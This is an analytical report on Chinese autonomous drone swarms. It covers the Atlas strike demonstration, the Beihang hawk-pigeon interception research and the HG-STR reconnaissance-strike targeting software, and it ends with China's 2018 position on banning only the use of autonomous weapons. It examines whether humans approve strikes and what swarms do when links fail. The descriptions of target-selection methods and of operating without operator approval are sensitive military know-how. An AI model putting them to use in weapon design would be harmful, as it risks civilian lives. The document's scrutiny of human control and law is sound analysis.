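Atlas consists of a launcher called Swarm-2, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launcher carries 48 fixed-wing drones and bears the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). It first appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. One operator can control up to 96 drones, enough to fill two launchers, according to CCTV+'s *China’s drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026), the script and shot list that CCTV supplied to foreign broadcasters.

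The drones come in three sizes. The smallest weigh about 10 kilograms and are cheap enough to use in large numbers, the medium ones stay in the air longer, and the largest carry more equipment. Depending on their payload, they scout, jam or attack. Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* attributes the list of payloads to an earlier CCTV broadcast, so the drones in this test may not have carried all of them.

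In the full programme, *Unmanned Competition* (无人之竞), Zhang Wei, an engineer at CETC's institute for intelligent technology, described a larger formation. Some drones sealed off an area while others searched it or circled a target, and a reserve group waited to replace losses. In the programme's Chinese text, CCTV compares the operator to someone holding almost a hundred kites by a single string. The comparison fits an operator who directs the group as a whole, since a person holding kites that way can't steer each one separately.

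Accounts differ on whether the limit of 96 drones applies to a person or a vehicle. CCTV says one technician can control that many. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational*, an analysis on a defence news site, cites Global Times in applying the limit to one command vehicle, but also mentions a single operator. Both can be true, but a command vehicle may hold several people, and the technician who directs the drones need not be the officer who authorises an attack. Neither account gives the crew's size.

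### The footage step by step

The clip for foreign broadcasters lasts 79 seconds. According to CCTV+'s shot list, it begins with the launcher releasing drones, then shows an operator at work and several screens showing the test range and the swarm. Over these images, Zhang announces that the swarm "has autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike" next. The clip cuts to the camera of one drone, which has locked on to the target and is closing in. It then shows a screen with the "designated target", followed by a drone hitting the target.

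This sequence covers detection, identification and engagement, but does not show anyone selecting the target or authorising the attack. The shot list also has no drone returning to assess the damage, although a full kill chain would include damage assessment.

The CCTV footage shows one Atlas drone hitting one vehicle on a range. CCTV did not say how many drones took part in the strike, and the claim about 96 drones comes from a separate part of the programme, so the footage does not show 96 drones attacking together.

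### Whether reconnaissance drones flew first

In CCTV's Chinese summary of 25 March, the system completes its reconnaissance and identifies the command vehicle before the launcher opens and releases drones. Army Recognition and Report give the events in the same order. CCTV does not say what did the reconnaissance while the launcher was still closed. Drones from another launcher or drones that had taken off earlier could have done it, but CCTV mentions neither.

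Other accounts put the launch before the identification. In EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), the launcher releases its drones and the system then locates the command vehicle. In FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, a machine transcript of the full programme, the launch cover also opens before Zhang announces the identification. We Are The Mighty, an American military website, reports that reconnaissance drones launched first and found the vehicle. CCTV described launching reconnaissance drones first as one of several possible orders for Atlas, and the website may have mistaken this option for a description of the test.

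The order of identification and launch affects what a person could have checked. If the software identified the vehicle first, an officer could have looked at the image before any armed drone took off. If the armed drones were already flying, the officer would have had to approve the attack over the radio link or call it off in time. CCTV edited the programme, so the order of the footage doesn't establish which came first.

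### Recognising, selecting and authorising

The software had to identify which of the three objects was the command vehicle, which is a question of fact. Selecting that vehicle as a target is a separate decision. An officer who recognises an enemy command vehicle may leave it alone, for example because intercepting its radio traffic is more useful than destroying it. The decision to authorise an attack also depends on things a picture of the vehicle may not show, such as the position of friendly troops.

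Zhang's statement that the swarm had identified the vehicle covers only recognition. Some English-language reports blurred the distinction between recognizing a target and choosing one. OODA Loop's *China unveils 96-unit autonomous kill chain drone swarm with 3-second launch speed* lists "target selection" among the functions that Atlas combines. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports more cautiously that Atlas "allegedly controlled everything on its own". Neither wording establishes who chose the target.

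### Three readings of who decided

The operator may have approved the strike off camera. The clip shows an operator working, and Zhang announces the identification before the strike, which would leave a moment for approval. Zhang also says "we" will carry out the strike, though engineers often talk this way about their machines. In that case, "autonomous strike" could mean that the drone flew and aimed by itself once the operator approved the strike.

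The same programme offers some indirect support. It also featured armed robot dogs, which can identify and target by themselves but need human confirmation to strike, according to 3DTested's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*. But the dogs are a different system, and the report mentions no such requirement for Atlas.

An unedited recording of the operator's screen, with a log of commands, would show whether anyone approved the attack. A test in which the operator refused permission would be even more informative, because it would show whether the drones attacked anyway. Approval at this point would be a human review of the target. Negotiators deleted a clause on such reviews from a UN draft.

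On the second reading, a person named "command vehicle" as the target before launch and the software found it. This reading has the best support, because the programme's narrator says beforehand that the swarm's main task is to strike the command vehicle (蜂群的主要任务就是打击其中的指控车). Army Recognition also refers to the "intended command vehicle". The shot list's "designated target" fits too, but it could also mean a target that the software had marked.

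Only one of the three objects was a command vehicle, so specifying that type was enough to identify the target. The software had to recognise the vehicle but did not have to choose between several valid targets. The mission order, as entered, would show what the operator had specified. A test with two command vehicles, or with none, would show what the software does when the order doesn't match exactly one object.

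The third reading is that the software chose and attacked the target on its own. The main evidence is that CCTV repeatedly calls both the identification and the strike "autonomous", and that no approval is visible. In the strongest version of this reading, the software also decided that a command vehicle was worth attacking. The narrator's description of the task makes this version unlikely, unless the description was only for viewers and nobody gave the swarm the same order.

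A weaker form of the third reading is much harder to rule out. A person may have named the type of vehicle, as in the second reading, and the software may then have picked a particular vehicle and attacked it without anyone's approval. The first two readings could also both be true, since an operator could have named the type before launch and approved the particular vehicle afterwards. The footage therefore supports the view that a person set the type of target, but it can't show whether anyone approved the attack after the software found the vehicle.

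To test whether the swarm selects targets independently, the developers could place a missile launcher on the range without mentioning it in the order. If the swarm attacked the launcher instead of only reporting it, it would be going beyond its task and choosing its own target. The developers would also have to log whether the operator could have stopped the attack, because a person who can intervene is still on the loop.

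### What 2 minutes and 21 seconds allows

Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds to keep the drones safely apart. A full launch of 48 drones has 47 intervals, so it takes 2 minutes and 21 seconds. Two launchers working at the same time could launch 96 drones in that period. The 79-second clip is too short to show a full launch without cuts.

A supervisor who used the launch time to examine the three objects on the range would have 47 seconds for each, enough to compare the image with the software's identification, look for people nearby and check the position against a map of friendly troops. If each of the 48 drones reported a different object, the supervisor would have less than three seconds per object, barely enough time to open the image. In either case, one person could not also check the payload, battery and radio link of every drone and would have to rely on the software to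 flag faults.

However, the launch does not set a fixed deadline for the decision. If the software identified the vehicle before launch, the supervisor could have studied it for as long as it stayed in place. If eight reconnaissance drones went first, the first armed drone would leave 24 seconds after the first of them, unless the supervisor paused the launch. Flight time would usually give the supervisor longer to decide. But if the drones flew at 100 kilometres an hour, the first would be almost four kilometres away when the last took off, so an armed drone could hit a nearby target before the launch was over.

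Drones can also wait over a target, unlike most missiles. Wang Yunfei, a Chinese military commentator quoted by EurAsian Times, counts this among the system's advantages because a drone can watch the target continuously and strike from close range. A supervisor could use that time to check the vehicle one last time, if the link worked and the software held the drone back until the supervisor responded.

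Army Recognition argues that human control over dozens of moving drones would be "too slow, too fragile or too limited". This is convincing for steering and avoiding collisions, which may need corrections within fractions of a second. It is weaker as an argument against having a person approve an attack on a single parked vehicle. In the situation CCTV showed, the operator could have given that approval in a few seconds while the drone was on its way.

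### Three prepared targets and no civilians

Picking one vehicle out of three similar ones is harder than finding a single vehicle in an empty field, so the test is some evidence that the software can recognize a target. But a program guessing at random would also be right one time in three. Five correct picks in a row would be stronger evidence, since random guessing would produce such a run only once in 243 tries. CCTV showed one success and did not give the number of attempts.

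It also didn't explain how the three targets differed or whether the developers had trained the software on these same objects. If they had, its success would be little evidence that it could identify unfamiliar vehicles. CETC's institute claims that Chinese swarms can screen targets and see through camouflage by combining sensor data from several drones. But Liang reports that the institute admits the swarms still need to get better at recognising small targets in cluttered surroundings. Zou and colleagues also list complex combat scenes as an unsolved problem for swarms of loitering munitions.

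The demonstration provides even less evidence about whether the system could be used lawfully. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military objects from civilian ones and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. All three objects on the range were prepared targets, so the worst possible mistake was hitting the wrong one. The software did not have to tell a command vehicle from a television van with a similar antenna.

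Even perfect target recognition would not ensure that an attack was lawful. An enemy command vehicle is normally a lawful target, but attacking it may become unlawful if a crowded bus stops alongside. Somebody then has to weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military value of destroying the vehicle, or delay the strike until the bus has left. Tests on a range without civilians can't show whether the system would detect the bus, alert the operator and hold fire. CETC's institute has called for more realistic drills, though with the stated aim of making swarms ready for combat sooner.

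### Operating without a signal

No published account describes what Atlas does when it loses contact with its operator, or mentions jamming during the strike test. In the Chinese text, Zhang describes a goal (目标是) for future development, which is for drones to understand their partners' intentions and complete a task together even with no signal at all. eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare*, citing the South China Morning Post, also presents this "coordination without communication" as a goal.

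Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, published by the American think tank FPRI, quotes the same remarks as claims about what the drones can already do. In this version, the engineers say that the drones can finish the mission "even with zero signal" and operate "without human controls". The Chinese wording does not support this, because Zhang was listing directions for research, which also included navigation without satellites and large mixed groups of drones in the air, on land and on water.

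These mixed groups are to work without people operating them (不用人操控) and, in Zhang's phrase, to "call the shots themselves" (自己说了算). CCTV uses the same verb, 操控, for the technician operating the 96 drones, so the aim seems to be to remove even that one operator. Two weeks earlier, Jiang Bin of the defence ministry had said that people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems. The two statements are compatible if Zhang meant only that the groups would fly and coordinate themselves while a commander still authorised attacks, but Zhang did not mention a commander.

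According to Liang, CETC's institute claimed in September 2026 that swarms of identical drones could already recover from communication disruptions by themselves. The claim was about Chinese swarms in general, and "recover" may only mean that the drones rebuild the network between them. It does not establish whether an Atlas drone would continue an attack during a disruption. A drone that had already locked on to the vehicle might hit it without further contact. A drone that was still searching would have to select which of the three objects to attack by itself, or turn back.

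## Two university studies: choosing a target and continuing without contact

The Atlas footage did not explain how a drone picks an opponent or how a group carries on when communication breaks down. Two Chinese universities have published research on these questions. Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing modelled fighting drones on hawks and pigeons. A team at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an developed HG-STR, software for drones that search for targets and strike them over poor radio links. Neither team describes a role for an operator in its published summaries.

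### Defenders modelled on hawks

The Wall Street Journal described the Beihang work in *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026). According to Inbox.lv's summary of that article, *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, the engineers observed how hawks select prey and trained defending drones to find and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft. They trained the attacking drones to escape as pigeons do. Some reports call these birds doves because Chinese uses one word for both. The engineers received a patent for the work in April 2024.

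The patent probably comes from the same research as *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), a paper from Beihang and Peng Cheng Laboratory. This is an inference from the matching birds and roles. The paper describes a game in which attackers try to reach a target and defenders try to catch them first. The defenders hunt like hawks, and the attackers move like pigeons flying home in a flock. No central computer directs the defenders, which lets the method work for large swarms.

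The engineers used interception time to work out where the defenders win. They drew lines through points with equal interception times, as a weather map does for places with equal air pressure. If an attacker is 60 seconds from the base, a defender that needs 40 seconds to reach the attacker can stop it, but one that needs 80 seconds arrives too late.

### Vulnerable, dangerous or hostile

The newspaper's account gives one criterion for choosing a target: vulnerability. It is less clear how the drones measure it, but other Beihang papers offer some clues. *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (He, Huo and colleagues, 2022) uses a "situation function" to decide which aircraft attack and which defend. In air-combat research, such a function usually combines the distance, speed and angle between two aircraft into a single score. A drone would score well if it were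 close behind a slower opponent and badly if that opponent were close behind it. If the patented method works similarly, each defender scores its opponents and pursues the one it has the best chance of catching.

A later paper, *Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method imitating the pursuit evasion behavior* (2024), adds a step in which software sorts the drones into groups and assigns their tasks. It also includes a proof that the game has a saddle point, which is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own. A pursuer that follows its strategy is therefore guaranteed a minimum result, whatever the other side does. The proof does not cover whether the pursuer should be chasing that aircraft.

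The most vulnerable opponent is also not always the one a commander would want to stop first. Suppose three drones approach a base. Two fly fast and carry warheads, while the third has a damaged propeller and lags behind. A hawk would take the straggler because any pigeon will feed it, but a commander would want the defenders to stop the two in front. The Beihang engineers may well have allowed for this, since they counted wins as well as captures, but the newspaper's phrase does not mention it.

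The game also leaves out identifying the enemy. The engineers divide the aircraft into two sides before it starts, so a defender can't attack a neutral one. In real air defence, a person or a machine has to tell an attacking drone from a friendly one or a television crew's camera drone. Making that distinction matters more as the list of targets grows. The Taipei Times (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Beihang applied for a patent in 2025 on using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to improve a swarm's decisions about "low, slow, small" threats. This military term covers drones and light aircraft, and light aircraft usually have people on board.

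Defenders may also not know what each attacker is heading for. Yue and Zhang (2025) address this in *Hawk-rabbit game architecture for unmanned aerial vehicle swarm multi-target defense* by using a range for the cost of each task, instead of one exact figure, to assign defenders. They report that their method pursues attackers more efficiently than the hawk-pigeon game. It handles uncertainty about an attacker's destination better, but it still assumes that every drone it pursues is an attacker.

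### Five against five in 5.3 seconds

In the test the newspaper reported, five hawk-like drones destroyed five pigeon-like drones in 5.3 seconds. A person approving each interception would have had about one second for each. At that speed, an operator could realistically only authorise the whole defence beforehand, or watch and try to stop it. Stopping it would be hard, because the fight would be over before most people understood what they were seeing.

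The argument from speed is weaker for attacks on parked vehicles like the one in the Atlas test. The officer has longer to decide, and the vehicle may have a crew inside, whereas shooting down a drone normally kills nobody.

The test was most likely a simulation. DroneXL (2026) describes it as "controlled testing", which could mean a simulation or real flights. But *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics* represents the drones by a mathematical model of movement in three directions and rotation around three axes, and the 2024 paper on grouping reports simulation results. The time of 5.3 seconds also suggests a simulation, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about 150 metres in that time, so real drones at that speed would have had to start very close together.

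An earlier Beihang University patent, *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method* (2021), uses the same pair of birds as the April 2024 patent and describes its test set-up in more detail. A blue team searches for the red team's base and attacks it, while the red team tries to intercept. The example uses 50 drones across the two teams and ran in MATLAB, a common program for engineering calculations, on a computer with an ordinary laptop processor.

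The method in the 2021 patent has six steps. Engineers set up the battlefield, and the software then controls the drones' movements, defines the strategies open to each side, calculates what each side gains from every combination of strategies, works out how often each side should use each strategy, and outputs the result. None of these steps involves an operator, so people influence the outcome only through the setup, for example by deciding where the base is.

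Working out how often to make each choice produces what game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose the attackers can come from the north or the south and the defenders can guard only one side well. If the defenders always guard the north, the attackers will learn to come from the south, so the defenders do better by varying their choice unpredictably. This makes human control harder, because if software makes such choices by a weighted draw, a supervisor who has studied the program knows how often it will make each choice but not which one it will make this time.

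Beihang researchers have also tested a hawk-inspired method in outdoor drone flights. In *Flight Verification of Multiple UAVs Collaborative Air Combat Imitating the Intelligent Behavior*, Duan, Huo and Fan (2018) modelled it on Harris's hawks because these birds hunt in groups. Fan worked at the Shenyang design institute of AVIC, the state aircraft manufacturer. The method steers each drone onto a set path at constant speed. The flights are evidence that real aircraft could carry out such manoeuvres, but they do not confirm the 5.3-second result, which came from later work.

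### A battlefield drawn as a graph

The Northwestern Polytechnical University study, *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is about attacks on moving targets that drones first have to find. It appeared online on 8 May in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, a leading Chinese aeronautics journal. HG-STR stands for Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning.

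A graph here is a set of points joined by lines. In HG-STR, the points stand for drones, moving targets and search areas, and the lines stand for relations between them. A line might show that a drone can see a certain target, or that a target was last seen in a certain area. The graph is "heterogeneous" because the points stand for different kinds of things, which the software treats differently. It is "spatio-temporal" because it covers where things are and how they change. The graph gains a point when a vehicle drives into view and loses one when the enemy shoots down a drone.

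Each drone has its own graph, which is centred on that drone and limited to what it can observe or receive from other drones. Two drones in the same swarm can therefore have different information about the battle. If one has detected a vehicle and the other has not received that information, they may make incompatible decisions.

In DroneXL's account of HG-STR, the graph also includes terrain and threats. A radar site is linked to the ground around it, the jammers that protect it and the positions it supports. A forest offers concealment, and a ridge blocks the line of sight. Zhang and colleagues' summary lists only drones, targets and search areas. Terrain may be part of how the software describes an area, or DroneXL may have been illustrating the general idea.

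The software uses this graph to decide jointly which object each drone should deal with and how much of the available resources to commit. With five drones, one known target and two unsearched areas, it might send three drones to the target and one to each area. The study's title calls this "integrated reconnaissance and strike", meaning that the same system searches and attacks. Such a system does not require a handover from scouts to attackers, at which a person would look at the pictures.

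HG-STR therefore covers the *select* step of the kill chain as well as the division of labour. Choosing the amount of force also affects the risk to people nearby, which a commander would normally have to weigh. Three warheads are more likely than one to destroy a lorry, but they are also more likely to kill bystanders.

Zhang and colleagues describe the design as an "upper-level tactical game" above "lower-level command execution". Both levels are software. The upper one decides what to do, and the lower one turns that decision into instructions for the drones.

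### A target that has gone out of sight

A drone often loses sight of a moving vehicle behind trees, buildings or smoke. If its software considered only the current image, the vehicle would disappear from its calculations, and the drone might switch to another task and then switch back a few seconds later. HG-STR has a memory of earlier observations to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that the memory is meant to steady the drones' decisions when observation is interrupted.

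Press reports go further, with DroneXL writing that the drones work out where the enemy is from the terrain, patterns of movement and what they saw moments earlier. Suppose a drone last saw a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour towards a ridge. Three minutes later, the lorry could be anywhere within two kilometres of that point, an area of about 13 square kilometres. After six minutes, the area grows to about 50 square kilometres. If there is only one road behind the ridge, the drone can search just that road.

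The estimate gets less reliable the longer the lorry stays hidden, and the drone has to recognise the lorry when it reappears. This is a problem for human control even if a person approved the original attack. If a second lorry comes out from behind the ridge, the drone may mistake it for the first and attack a vehicle the operator did not approve. A designer could limit this risk by making approval expire after, say, one minute without sight of the target. The drone would then need new approval, or have to abandon the attack if it had no link to the operator.

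### What the 100 per cent kill rate measures

DroneXL reports that HG-STR achieved a 100 per cent kill rate in simulation at speeds useful in combat. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* says only that the system "could" let drones find and destroy every designated target across vast areas.

Zhang and colleagues report more modest figures in their summary. They compared HG-STR with two older approaches on missions to search several areas and attack targets in them. One approach used fixed rules, perhaps as simple as "attack the nearest target". HG-STR improved the task completion rate by 37.14 per cent over these rules, which could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the rate was 60 per cent with the fixed rules, it would have been about 82 per cent with HG-STR if the increase was relative, or 97 per cent if it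 was in percentage points.

The other approach, global optimisation, looks for the best plan for the whole swarm. This becomes slow because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of drones and targets. If each of ten drones can attack any one of eight targets, there are more than a billion ways to assign them. HG-STR cut the time for one decision from seconds to milliseconds. That matters for a drone that has to change course constantly, but most of these decisions are about where to fly or search and need no approval. An operator could take ten seconds to approve a strike without having to delay the other decisions.

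When the drones could communicate only over very short distances, they still succeeded in 94 per cent of tasks. This does not necessarily conflict with the 100 per cent kill rate, since the two figures may come from different conditions and measure different things. But the lower figure is more useful because it comes from the situation for which the team designed the software.

DroneXL says the perfect score reflects the simulator as much as the software. It adds that weather, deception, damaged sensors and the presence of civilians make real combat harder than a simulation. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures, since a method that fails one time in ten would still complete all 20 about one time in eight.

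A kill rate also counts only the targets destroyed, not what else the drones hit. If an area contains eight military vehicles and four civilian lorries, a swarm that destroys all twelve has a kill rate of 100 per cent. To judge whether software chooses targets well, evaluators would also need the share of its attacks that hit something it should have left alone. Neither Zhang and colleagues' summary nor DroneXL's report gives this figure.

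Missions across vast areas would also make it hard for an operator to foresee what the drones will find. If ten drones split an area of 100 by 100 kilometres equally, each would have 1,000 square kilometres to search. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and sees a strip one kilometre wide would need ten hours to cover its share, and vehicles could enter or leave the area in that time.

### Three kinds of lost contact

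Reports on HG-STR often say that it works when communications fail, but drones can lose contact with each other, with their operator, or with the target they are following. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) presents the software as a solution to current swarms' dependence on stable links, but does not distinguish links between drones from the link to a human operator.

| Lost contact | What the drones lose | Beihang's hawk-pigeon game | HG-STR |
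|---|---|---|---|
| Between drones | Shared information and an agreed division of tasks | No reported test | Tested with very short radio range |
| With the operator | New orders, approvals, recall and stop commands | No reported test | No reported test |
| With the target | Current knowledge of where it is and what it is | No reported test | The drones see only part of the area, and a memory covers interruptions |

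The hawk-pigeon game might still work if some links fail, because the defenders don't depend on a central computer. But the engineers judged it by win rate, number of captures and how long the drones were active, none of which measures what happens when a link fails.

In HG-STR, the drones' network keeps breaking into pieces. Each drone uses the messages it still receives, and the software gives more weight to those most relevant to its decision. In the hardest test, the radio range was very short, but drones could still exchange information when they came close to each other. The 94 per cent result therefore applies to a swarm with poor communication, and it may be lower for drones that cannot communicate at all.

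The published results do not test the loss of the link to the operator, the link that matters most for human control. The simulation, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has no operator, and the swarm chooses its own targets from the start. A test of lost contact would begin after an operator had given the swarm an order. It would cut the link at different moments and record whether the drones returned, waited, carried on or picked new targets. The televised NUDT test, in which drones kept searching under interference, also did not establish what a swarm does after losing contact with its operator.

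### Why the missing operator proves little

Neither *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics* nor the HG-STR study mentions an operator, an approval step, a recall or a stop command in its published summary. This doesn't show that a weapon based on either study would lack them, because researchers who write about algorithms usually isolate one problem and leave out the rest of the system.

A manufacturer could also add an approval step without changing how the software chooses targets. HG-STR might assign three drones to attack a certain vehicle, and the system could then send a picture to an operator and wait for approval. The software's choice would be a proposal, and the operator would be in the loop. The same software could run in a weapon that attacks without waiting for approval.

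Patents are even less likely to mention such a step, because an applicant has to claim something new and a stop button is not new. The six steps in Beihang's 2021 patent do not include an operator, but this is weak evidence that a weapon using the method would lack one.

Documents from buyers would be more informative, because a buyer has to say what a system should do. Reuters examined Chinese military tenders and patents. In two dozen of them, according to the Taipei Times, the military was trying to integrate AI into drones so they could recognise and track targets and work together in formation "with little human intervention". That wording covers detection, identification and coordination but leaves open who approves an attack, and "little" intervention could still include a person making one important decision.

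The figures of 5.3 seconds and 94 per cent apply to software that acts without human approval. An approval step could make both worse, because a pigeon-like drone might escape while the operator was looking at the screen, or a vehicle might drive out of range.

An approval step would hamper HG-STR more, because the software is meant for places where radio links fail and approval would often not get through. If an operator approved particular vehicles as targets before the link failed, the swarm could not attack anything it found later. Zhang and colleagues report how well a swarm performs in simulation when it chooses its own targets, but they give no figure for a swarm that may attack only targets a person has already approved.

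## The 2018 call for a ban on use but not on development

In April 2018, China called for a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its diplomats told campaigners that the call did not cover developing or producing them. Under such a ban, a Chinese laboratory could go on developing software like HG-STR, which chooses its own targets in simulation. China's position took shape over sixteen months, during which its diplomats supported a binding treaty, left it out of their next paper, and supported it again a few days later.

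### The papers of December 2016 and April 2018

In the first document, the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, considered them incapable of proportionate decisions, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable. It argued that national reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems because the reviews differ from state to state and are not binding. China therefore supported a binding treaty on the use of LAWS, modeled on the CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons.

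The proposed ban was thus limited to use from the start. This limit fits poorly with the same paper's warning that the "development and use" of LAWS would make wars cheaper and more frequent, because a protocol on use would not address any danger that comes from development.

China's 2018 position paper also dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. The demand was fair, since states understand these phrases very differently, but the paper does not provide a definition.

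At the first meeting of the GGE, in November 2017, China urged states to act before autonomous weapons did any harm, warning against building the fence after the sheep are eaten (Acheson 2017, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*). The proverb is a good argument for preventing a weapon's development, which a ban on use alone would not do.

China's next position paper appeared in April 2018. Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, compared it with the first in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) and found that it no longer supported a binding protocol. China instead recommended "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It was still concerned about civilians and asked all countries to take precautions, but it also introduced the five characteristics, which narrowed the range of weapons under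 discussion. It wanted no prejudged outcome that might "impede the development of AI technology".

Not everyone sees a retreat. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an online forum, quotes an article from the Chinese Journal of International Politics according to which China continued to endorse a binding instrument in 2018. Both accounts can be right if the article's claim refers to the delegation's speeches, because Kania's point is about the paper. The omission, which did not last long, could have been a change of policy, a compromise between ministries or a matter of emphasis.

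### The statement of 13 April 2018

The GGE devoted Friday 13 April, the last day of its spring meeting, to what states should do about autonomous weapons. The options included a new treaty, a political declaration, a code of conduct and more discussion. China spoke third that day and again near the end, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). Kania quotes the delegation as announcing its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems".

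The statement says "use", but a listener could easily have taken that as shorthand for a ban that also covered development and production. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wanted states to prevent all three, asked the delegation what the call covered and received an answer the same day. Speaking to the meeting after the governments had finished, the Campaign (2018) welcomed China's support and added that China had confirmed its call was limited to use.

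The coalition's post at the end of the week, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Convergence on retaining human control of weapons systems*, used a stronger verb, saying that the delegation had "stressed" the limit. Wareham (2018), the coalition's coordinator, gave the fullest version in *Report on Activities*, writing that the delegation supported a ban on use "but not development or production". The explicit exclusion therefore comes from the campaigners' account of a reply to their question. They had no obvious reason to invent it, since a call for a complete ban from a country as powerful as China would have suited them much better.

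Wareham's report lists 26 countries that wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and 32 that wanted to negotiate new law. China is on both lists and is the only country marked with an asterisk, which refers to a note explaining that its call does not extend to development or production. The coalition could reasonably have left China off the first list. Four days before the Chinese statement, Human Rights Watch (2018), a founder of the coalition, had told the same meeting that requiring meaningful human control and prohibiting development, production and use were "two sides of the same coin". A reader who sees the total of 26 without the asterisk will think that China supported banning development and production as well as use.

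### What a ban on use would leave legal

Suppose a Chinese institute designs a swarm of 200 drones that destroys anything resembling an air-defence vehicle and that nobody can stop after launch. Under a ban on use alone, the institute could write the software, run it in simulators and test it with live warheads against empty vehicles on a range. A factory could build 10,000 of the drones. The PLA could parade them through Beijing, store them near the coast and train crews to launch them. China would break the rule only when a unit launched them against an enemy.

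This assumes that "use" means use in armed conflict, which the delegation apparently did not spell out. Negotiators would also have to decide when use begins. An officer might legally launch a supervised swarm that later loses its radio link and chooses its own targets. The officer has done nothing wrong if use is judged at launch, but may have broken the treaty without making any further decision if it is judged at the strike. Judging it at the strike would in effect make the treaty regulate what drones do after losing their link.

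A ban on use can still affect development indirectly. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine, while studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon, whether its use would be illegal. China is a party, according to an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. If a treaty banned the use of fully autonomous weapons, Chinese lawyers would have to check the imaginary swarm against that rule during its development. But each government conducts its own reviews and need not publish them, and Chinese diplomats called such reviews inadequate in 2016.

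### What the laser protocol bans

On 13 October 1995, states at a CCW conference in Vienna adopted the protocol that China took as its model, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the parties may not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and "shall not transfer such weapons to any State or non-State entity".

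According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the protocol does not stop armies using lasers in combat for other purposes, allows for accidental blinding by legitimate lasers, and has no provisions for checking whether states comply.

China's 2018 call was narrower than this model, or at least less clear, because neither the reported statement nor the reply to the campaigners mentions transfer.

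| Activity | Laser protocol | China's call of April 2018, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stockpiling and display | Allowed | Allowed, if the ban covers use only |
| Transfer to others | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Use | Banned | Banned |

If "use only" is meant literally, a Chinese company could sell a fully autonomous weapon abroad, and only the buyer would break the rule by firing it. However, the delegation may have assumed that a protocol similar to the one on lasers would likewise ban transfers.

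The question has some commercial relevance because Chinese manufacturers advertise armed drones as autonomous. Ziyan's Blowfish, a small unmanned helicopter, is a well-known example. But an advertisement is poor evidence of what a customer receives. "Autonomous" may refer only to takeoff and route-following, and an export version may have different software from the advertised one. Even with full technical details, experts might disagree on how to classify the aircraft. Kania (2020) observes in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the boundary between a very precise "smart weapon" and a partly or fully autonomous one is contested. A ban on transfer would force exporters and customs officials to draw that line for each sale.

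### The case for banning only use

The strongest practical reason to leave development out of a ban is that civilian and military autonomy share most of their technology. Drones can use the same software to divide up a search area whether they are looking for a missing hiker or a missile launcher, and a broad ban on developing it would harm farms, rescue services and delivery companies. Many governments shared this concern in April 2018. According to the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018), delegates stressed that regulation should not restrict new technologies in the civilian sector. China (2022) warned in a working paper that broader discussions of such dual-use technology would produce more disagreement and make any outcome less likely.

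In response, the campaigners passed on a suggestion from engineers and roboticists that a definition should focus on the functions of selecting and engaging targets. A ban on developing weapons that do both without human control would not cover rescue drones, because they do not engage targets. This approach works well for complete weapons, but less well for components such as target-ranking software, which can be used in weapons with or without a human approval step.

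A ban on development would also be hard to verify. Inspectors would need access to military laboratories and source code, which no major power is likely to grant. Even if they found that a swarm needed human approval before every strike, engineers could later remove that requirement. Supporters of a use-only rule can argue that a narrower ban is better than a broader one that nobody can check.

The experience with lasers gives them some further support. Pytlak (2018), in *Choices*, reports that several states at the April meeting cited the 1995 protocol as a precedent. The United States had worked on laser weapons for more than two decades and resisted restrictions until shortly before the conference that adopted the protocol, so a government's opposition to a treaty need not be permanent. The Chinese state arms company Norinco made a portable laser called the ZM-87, intended mainly to blind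 people, and reportedly ended production in 2000 because of the protocol, after building about 22. The protocol did not require Norinco to stop production, but it banned the weapon's use and sale, which left little reason to make it.

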